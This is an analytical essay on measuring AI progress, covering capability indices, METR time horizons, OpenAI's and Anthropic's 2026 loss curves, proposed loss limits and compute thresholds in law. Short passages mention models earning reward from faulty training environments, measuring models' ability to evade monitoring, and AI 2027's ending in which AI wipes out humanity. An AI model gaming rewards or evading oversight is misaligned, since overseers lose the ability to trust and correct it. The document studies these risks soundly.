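The index has risen along fairly straight lines, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. People cite the index's chart for steady progress and METR's for explosive progress, but the two formulas are nearly the same. METR's can be rearranged as:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

The logarithm of the time horizon, h, replaces capability, and the logarithm of the task length, t, replaces difficulty. If capability in this sense rises at a steady rate, the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

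Lewis therefore describes the time horizon as roughly an exponentiated test score, with every 6 percentage points on METR's tasks worth about one doubling. Epoch AI's copy of METR's original results shows the pattern:

| Model | Average score on METR's tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 36% | 5 minutes |
| o1-preview | 49% | 22 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 289 minutes |

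The score a little more than doubled while the horizon grew 54-fold, or by nearly six doublings. That is about 7 points per doubling.

The exponential is still real, since METR measured how long people took and nothing forced the times to fit so neatly. Lewis suggests the pattern comes from people, because the time someone needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Recalling a multiplication fact takes a second, while a doctoral exam question could take an untrained person weeks of study. Yet few would say the doctoral student is hundreds of thousands of times better at mathematics.

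Treating hours as units of ability leads to odd conclusions. METR's estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, which would make one version update a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The same is true of any quantity that more than doubles, so this is a reason to be cautious about the scale rather than evidence that Opus 4.6 is special. Lewis accepts that time could still be the right unit for some purposes, since employers pay for labour by the hour.

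When Epoch AI launched the index, it calculated that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 6 points a year means the time horizon doubles every ten months, and 14 points a year means it doubles every 4.3 months. The index's straight line and the time horizon's exponential curve can therefore describe the same progress, and neither shape is enough to tell whether AI is improving steadily or explosively.

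### Could newer tests have caused the 2024 acceleration?

Lewis also thinks the 2024 acceleration could be partly an artefact. From 2024 on, researchers released many new benchmarks, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, where reasoning models do best. If such benchmarks gain weight in the index, what the index measures as general capability shifts towards the strengths of the newest models, and they appear to pull ahead faster. Benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones on average, so they separate models more sharply.

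METR's tasks may have a similar join. The shortest quarter are mostly single steps of software work, and most of the rest are longer projects. Suppose one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 98%. They are hard to tell apart on a single step, but on a project of 20 steps that must all succeed, their chances are 0.95^20 = 36% and 0.98^20 = 67%. Steady improvement per step would therefore look like faster progress once models reached the longer tasks. Lewis finds that progress on METR's tasks sped up at about that point. If the join explains this, METR's graph and the index both show a speedup in 2024 partly because both moved to tests that separate models more clearly at about the same time.

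This account also fits WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that has no join and shows no acceleration. But Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Older benchmarks may have shallow slopes only because most models tested on them score near the top, and the fitting method might handle steeper benchmarks correctly. He did not refit the index separately on earlier and later benchmarks.

Epoch AI's checks partly answer the objection. Its results held when the researchers corrected for how often companies released models, which deals with the problem of many small upgrades. Ho and colleagues also dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the overall growth rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases. But random removal can't reveal a bias that most of the newer tests share. A better check would run old and new models on one fixed set of tests, wide enough to challenge all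 of them and chosen without regard to what reasoning models do well.

The jump in scores at the end of 2024 is better supported than the faster slope afterwards. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5, which came out two months later, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. This comparison depends only on the order of the two scores. The claim that progress then became more than twice as fast assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale, and it is most credible for mathematics and programming.

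### Order and dates

Some uses of the index don't need equal units. It is good at ranking models whose scores are well apart, and it can show how many months one developer trails another. In Epoch AI's September data, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3. The best American models had passed that level in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind, though the uncertainty in its score means the lag could be anywhere from three to seven months. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change the estimated lag, provided the models stayed in the same order.

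Close rankings are much less dependable. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, but the intervals extend several points on either side of each score, and a different mix of benchmarks could put either model ahead.

### Thermometers without fixed points

Lewis compares AI measurement to the early history of temperature. The first thermometers also covered limited ranges, since mercury freezes at −39°C and alcohol boils at 78°C. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so thermometers that agreed at two fixed points disagreed in between, and nobody could tell which was right. Scientists improved the instruments and the theory together over a long period. They eventually used thermodynamics to define temperature through the efficiency of an ideal heat engine, which doesn't depend on any liquid.

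AI researchers have no equivalent of the freezing and boiling water that early thermometer makers used to check their instruments, because no task marks the same level of capability for every kind of model. AI measures also differ more than early thermometers, which disagreed only slightly. One AI measure rises in a straight line while another grows exponentially. Loss has a definite unit, but Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which is easy to measure precisely but only loosely related to intelligence.

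He hopes a theory might one day do for capability what thermodynamics did for temperature. Until then, he would rather argue about specific questions, such as whether AI is causing more cyberattacks, and use economic figures for the broad picture. This is sensible, although economic effects may arrive too late to serve as a warning.

Carbon dioxide is easier to measure with a single number than AI capability. Chemists could define its concentration before anyone knew how much warming it would cause, because every molecule counts the same whatever its effects. Capability has many parts, including coding, mathematics and vision, and models improve at them at different rates. To combine these parts into one number, someone has to decide how much each counts, and there is no theory yet for choosing the right weights.

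## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Loss needs no such weights because it is a single quantity with a definite unit. A company can calculate it on the same text for every model it trains. But the leading AI companies almost never published their models' losses until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December.

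In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI developers to slow down together. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that this left open how anyone would measure their speed. The exchange grew out of that problem, and Pachocki proposed using loss as the measure.

### Thirteen models and one sample of code

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He treats prediction and compression as the same skill. A program can store a text in less space by giving short codes to the tokens a model expects and long codes to the others, so better predictions make a smaller file.

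OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models (models straight after pretraining) on one fixed sample of its own source code, which it had held out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives several of the values. The other two columns below follow from the loss. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next token is e^(−loss), and the size of the compressed text in bits per token is the loss divided by 0.693.

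| | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| Model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Range OpenAI expects to enter next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 |

Pachocki associates these small steps with large differences in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and he expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

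Private code is a sensible test text because outsiders can't have copied it onto the web, where a later model might train on it. But OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models more capable without lowering the loss.

Pachocki wants developers to adopt what he calls common limits, based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify that. Sam Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

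A limit based on loss would catch improvements that a limit on training compute would miss. A company that finds a better training method can build a stronger model without using more compute, but the improvement would still show up as a lower loss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal comment, and thought loss was a better guide than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

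### The break in February 2026

Two days after the post, Cotra and Denain (2026) published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR. They fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out its newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The factor of seven is less certain than the break itself. METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ratio is sensitive to the fit because the early slope is close to zero. With the later slope held at 0.156, an early slope of 0.039 would give a ratio of four, and one of 0.016 a ratio of ten.

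The early decline was also uneven. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, a larger drop than a slope of 0.022 a year would produce in three years. The loss then hardly changed for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2, except that GPT-4.5, a larger model, reached about 0.876. The slope of 0.022 a year therefore averages an early drop with a long plateau. The second decline began with GPT-5.3.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the curve as confirmation that pretraining still delivers gains, after a period when reinforcement learning got most of the attention. He would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That chart would be more informative than the one OpenAI published. If compute grows at a constant rate, a scaling law predicts that the loss will fall by less each year. A steeper fall means that OpenAI increased its compute unusually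 fast, improved its methods or data, or both, and release dates alone can't show which.

### Faster research or a catch-up

The most alarming interpretation is that research has sped up, perhaps because AI now does some of it. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that he expects AI to contribute to them. But this is a forecast for 2027, so it doesn't explain a break in February 2026.

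gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, came a model known as Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI could apply all of that research at once, and it also had computing power that its earlier runs had not used. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three or four months, there was time to scale up again. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

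OpenAI's long plateau before 2026 fits the idea that it was catching up on a backlog, and so does Anthropic's curve. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company whose loss had kept falling would have less to catch up on. Catching up probably explains much of the size of the break in OpenAI's curve, but the faster fall at Anthropic is consistent with some real acceleration in research.

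Capability scores have a similar history. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist separated the two companies' ECI trends. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, the second acceleration may be due to Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later, rather than to a new cause such as AI agents helping with research. This argument concerns reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, but it is a good reason to check whether an apparent change in the whole field comes from one company.

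The choice of explanation matters a great deal for forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up, the average rate over the whole record is a better guide than the rate since February. The loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT in November 2022, to 0.76 by November 2026, or about 0.058 a year. From 0.76, the three rates give very different waits:

| Assumed fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
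|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (rate before February 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.058 (average over four years) | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| 0.156 (rate since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |

The slowest rate is the least plausible because it depends on a plateau that has ended. The fastest rate will hold only if OpenAI can repeat this year's gains without another backlog of unused research.

### Could the break be an artefact?

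OpenAI's change of tokenizer with GPT-4o could have distorted the curve. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published losses may not correct for it. A tokenizer that splits the same code into fewer tokens makes each token harder to predict on average, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. If the new tokenizer needed 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.904 × 0.97 = 0.877 on the old scale, and the improvement since GPT-4 would be 0.033 instead of 0.006.

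Such an error would make the plateau look flatter than it was and exaggerate the ratio between the two slopes. It could not produce the 2026 drop, which came long after the switch, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph could be an artefact. One of his concerns is that recent models train with more emphasis on code, which would make their loss on a sample of code fall faster than their loss on text in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence against this. He measured the losses of 19 open models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and the three sets of losses correlated strongly. Code is therefore a reasonable stand-in for other text among open models, but this result can't rule out a sudden change in OpenAI's own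 training mix in early 2026.

The small sample of code matters less than the small number of models. If the errors on single tokens had a standard deviation of 2 and were independent, the average over 100,000 tokens would have a standard error of about 0.006. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger, but OpenAI's loss has fallen by more than 0.1 since GPT-5.2. All the models were also tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or difficult passage would affect every point similarly. But with so few models, only a handful of points determine the steeper line.

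A better reason for doubt is that capability scores show no matching break. METR expected one, since loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence, but found none at that time in the ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI). In a research note of 5 December, its staff suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as when reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI's benchmark scores could therefore have risen steadily, through better reasoning while the loss was flat and through better pretraining once the loss began to fall. METR calls this only a possible explanation, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

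### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote the company's reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also published a loss curve that runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Each company measured loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

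Kaplan nonetheless thinks loss would make a poor limit on its own, mainly because it is blind to reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

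GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points in capability, so most of the difference in ability must have come after pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

A model with a higher loss can even score higher on capability. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on AECI. AECI comes from a competitor of OpenAI, but that hardly weakens the comparison, because o1 and GPT-4.5 have almost the same scores on Epoch AI's index.

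These examples show that loss alone is not enough to rank finished models. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which combined loss with other measurements. A limit on loss might still restrict what reinforcement learning can build on, even if the same base model can support a wide range of abilities.

### How companies could get round a limit

*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Kaplan's second objection, that companies could make their losses look worse without weakening their models. They could do this by changing the training setup or the test format, which he thinks would cost almost nothing.

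Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that can never output the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Suppose instead that a base model wasted 5% of its probability on nonsense at every position. Each correct token would get 5% less, which would raise the loss by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05. At the pace since February, that would cancel four months of measured progress, even though users would never notice the fault if later training removed it.

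Kaplan also worries that under a limit, a company that couldn't improve its pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which set tasks and score the model's attempts. If the scoring in one of them is faulty, the model can earn rewards for behaviour nobody wanted. Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents, but Kaplan describes it as preliminary and circumstantial, so the danger of this shift is plausible but not established.

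Lorica notes that companies could also keep developing better pretraining methods while a limit was in force. They might then cross several limits in quick succession once they had permission. If gw's account is right, OpenAI's drop in 2026 would be a mild example, since the company had accumulated two years of research before training a model that used all of it.

Kaplan would also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with a proposal from Amodei that a company wait for a period after training a new model before using any internal model that advances the frontier to develop stronger AI. The extra measures are closer than loss to what people fear, but they are harder to make, and measuring overall capability would bring back the problem of weights that loss avoids.

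Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and many used far less. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI development, but his figures support Pachocki's choice of a measure that reflects better methods as well as larger training runs.

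### How much a limit might slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how fast models would improve if their loss stayed the same. He took reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, and fitted a formula of this form:

ECI score = constant + a × loss + b × release date

He adjusted the losses for differences in tokenization and used only text written after every model's training cutoff. The coefficient b, the gain per year between models with equal loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open reasoning models improved over the period.

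If the result applied to the leading companies, freezing the loss would roughly halve the pace of progress. A gain that now takes one year would take 1.9 years, or between 1.3 and 2.9 years across the confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doesn't consider this a fatal objection, because half speed might be better than full speed and could even be the right amount of slowing.

The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The wide range of model sizes helps it separate the effect of loss from that of release date, because a small new model can have the same loss as a large old one. But 19 models over 18 months is little evidence on which to base a policy, and nobody was limiting loss during that time. Under a limit, companies would move their best researchers and spare compute to reinforcement learning, so progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up. Ivanov therefore treats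 halving as the most such a limit could achieve, and he is unsure whether even that applies to closed models.

### Measured against Mauna Loa

OpenAI's curve meets the standards of the carbon dioxide record better than most AI series do. It tracks loss on one fixed text, which the company calculates directly from the probabilities its models assign. Epoch AI has to infer compute from scattered evidence, and METR's time horizon depends on how long its contractors took. Loss also has no ceiling of the kind that ended METR's graph. As models approach the floor, improvements shrink and differences between models get harder to distinguish, but the same text can still be used to measure new models.

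OpenAI seems to have used the same method throughout, apart from the doubt about the tokenizer. Methods differ between companies, so if two companies adopted the same loss value as a limit, they would be committing to different things. Ivanov showed that this part of the problem is solvable by testing models from several developers on the same recent text and correcting for tokenization, which put them on one scale.

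He could do so only because the models were open. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their base models and test samples private, so nobody outside either company can repeat the measurements. Outsiders also can't tell whether the 13 models OpenAI chose are typical of everything it trained. NOAA can check Scripps's Mauna Loa readings against its own instruments and air samples, whereas METR could only fit new lines to the points OpenAI had supplied.

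Publication may also make the series less reliable from now on. Until November 2026, nobody outside OpenAI had seen the points or could react to them, and the company's researchers wanted the loss to be as low as possible. If the common limits take effect, a company close to a limit will have a reason to report a higher loss than its model achieved.

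## How the trends were used in warnings, forecasts and law

In a warning based on one of these AI trends, the chart supports a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, and a separate premise explains why that ability would be dangerous. Climate warnings have the same structure, with the physics of trapped heat as the separate premise. In AI, these premises are much less settled than the trends.

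### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, forecasts effective compute by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning in steps or using tools. He couldn't measure this on the same scale, but he thought it mattered about as much as the growth in compute.

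Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he compared the change in ability to that between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expected about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and therefore another jump in ability of the same size. He thought this could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI able to do the work of an AI researcher. He wrote that the forecast "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

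It requires more than that, because two trends of half an order of magnitude a year add up to four orders of magnitude in four years. The total reaches five only if compute grows a thousandfold, which he considered plausible rather than very likely. The comparison with children matters more, because the compute data don't show how much ability another tenfold increase will bring.

The forecast has been more accurate than its account of the causes. A hundredfold increase over Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute would be 2 × 10^27 FLOP, but most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26. Better methods, better data and reinforcement learning have contributed more than he expected, and larger training runs have contributed less.

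In a later essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that a company with an automated researcher could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. They might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and so produce AI vastly more capable than people. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, he adds that nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably. He thinks the problem is solvable, but that things could easily go wrong if AI improved so fast.

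The main question is how much the need for experiments would limit automated research. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and automating them doesn't supply more. Aschenbrenner answers that a million times more research effort only has to speed up progress tenfold, and that automated researchers could avoid bugs, choose experiments better and test more ideas at small scale. This is reasonable, but it is a judgement he hasn't tested by measurement. He credits James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling counterargument, that tens of thousands of academic researchers already work on machine learning and contribute little to progress at the leading companies. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues supports this counterargument. If most gains in efficiency appear only as compute grows, extra researchers with a fixed amount of compute will find fewer of them.

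### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, relies on METR's time horizon instead. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025. The group later acknowledged in *Beyond The Last Horizon* that people had accused it of relying too heavily on straight-line trends, but it defended such trends as a good starting point.

The supporting analysis, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability in March 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years. Both gave a probability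 of 40% or more to growth faster than exponential, which they modelled by making each doubling 10% shorter than the last.

These choices affect the date as follows, before adjustments for cost, speed and AI's own help with research:

| Horizon needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work | April 2031 | April 2028 |

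If each doubling takes less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, so even a very demanding requirement adds only a few months to the forecast. The evidence for such growth was a handful of recent models and the idea that going from one-month to two-month projects is easier than going from one-day to two-day projects. The early dates therefore depended at least as much on an assumption about the curve's future shape as on METR's measurements.

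The group chose 2027 for the title because it was one of the most likely single years, but Jurkovic's overall median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. In May 2025, after criticism, Lifland moved the time-horizon model's median from 2027 to 2029. The new model in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had.

By August 2026 the forecasters had largely stopped trusting the time horizon as a guide. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says it is unclear what horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which has a clearer endpoint but a present value that is harder to measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gives median estimates that AI makes coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every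 five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the present speedup is only 1.2-fold, the top of the range METR measured, reaching full automation would take 33 months.

The AI 2027 scenario leads from superhuman coders to disaster only if AI research accelerates until it produces superintelligence, and that superintelligence has goals its developers didn't intend. The podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) treats both as separate topics from the growth of time horizons. In one of the scenario's two endings, the leading company keeps racing and the AI wipes out humanity, while in the other the company slows down and people stay in control. The same trends lead up to both endings, so readers couldn't use measurements of those trends to predict which one to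 expect.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the official assessment, is more cautious. It drew on more than 100 experts to review the evidence for governments. Its account of progress cites exponential growth in computing power since 2012, along with better algorithms and data, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

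Bengio and colleagues use the trend to discuss what AI may soon be able to do, and they treat the risks as a separate question with its own evidence. For example, losing control of an AI system would require a system that can undermine oversight and tends to do so, and compute is relevant only to whether it can. Their report makes no specific policy recommendations, which makes it harder to fault than *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027* but gives governments less guidance on when to act.

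### Did forecasters trust the charts enough?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts.

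Benjamin Todd had himself argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and his forecasts were faster than most. They were still too slow on several measures:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
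| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

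Most of these misses follow from the acceleration of 2024, so they are closer to one large surprise than to a dozen independent ones. Forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Would extending a line have done better? It depends on the line. In early 2025 METR's data supported a doubling time of seven months over the long run, or about 3.5 months since 2024. Starting from 15 minutes at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon would reach three hours on these dates:

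| Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|
| 7 months | March 2027 |
| 4.5 months (*AI 2027*) | July 2026 |
| 3.5 months | March 2026 |
| Actual | April 2026 |

The recent trend was almost exactly right, even though it rested on only a few models. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the match is a little less precise than it looks. Todd says he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the slower one. That was a sensible hedge, because the 2018 compute trend had also looked steep and recent, and anyone who extended it was soon wrong by orders of magnitude.

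People who followed the trends closely forecast benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Around the start of 2025, their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also nearly right for RE-Bench, somewhat too high for SWE-Bench Verified, and too low for a computer-use test and a cybersecurity test.

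The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects in the world. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, whereas many of them had assumed growth of two- to threefold a year. Extrapolating at that rate would have given at most $19.2 billion, even from the correct starting point. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

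Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no better at forecasting than those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree in this way, and Erdil expects AGI to take decades. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is therefore a reason to trust someone's next benchmark forecast, but much weaker support for their view of the danger.

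*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, found that experts and superforecasters both expected a larger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. The creators of *AI 2027* now estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which Todd says makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue forecast was too low. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

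### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers turned training compute into a legal test. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Four measures set a compute threshold:

| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | What a developer must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Duties began in August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
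| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
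| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these measures bans a model for exceeding a compute threshold. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it close to California's law. The changes replaced a test based on compute spending with California's revenue test.

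Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Far fewer have crossed the American threshold of 10^26, and Grok 4 is the clearest case. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, a little over twice as many as it projects above the American one. Secrecy makes any count uncertain. If Epoch AI labels an estimate of 3 × 10^25 Speculative, the true figure could be below both thresholds or above both. Developers know their own totals, but a regulator who wants to check them faces the same uncertainty as outside researchers.

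Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such rules would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In one of her examples, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon 180B, released the year before. By the usual rule for estimating compute, it used about a fifth as much in training. Training compute also leaves out gains from computation done when a model is used. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other measures of risk.

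Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), although they agreed that compute is a crude proxy. They proposed using it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The precautions a model needs would then depend on tests of the model itself. Compute suits this filtering role because it is easy to calculate, known in advance, related to capability and hard to reduce without making the model worse.

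Hooker and the two defenders disagree less than their titles suggest, since none of them would judge a model's danger by compute alone. It matters which mistakes the filter makes, because catching a harmless model gives the developer some unnecessary paperwork, while missing a dangerous one means nobody examines it more closely.

Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Better methods made this likely. If efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, matching a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take only about 5 × 10^24 three years later, half the EU's threshold. Jakub Pachocki's proposed limits on loss are partly a response to this weakness of compute thresholds.

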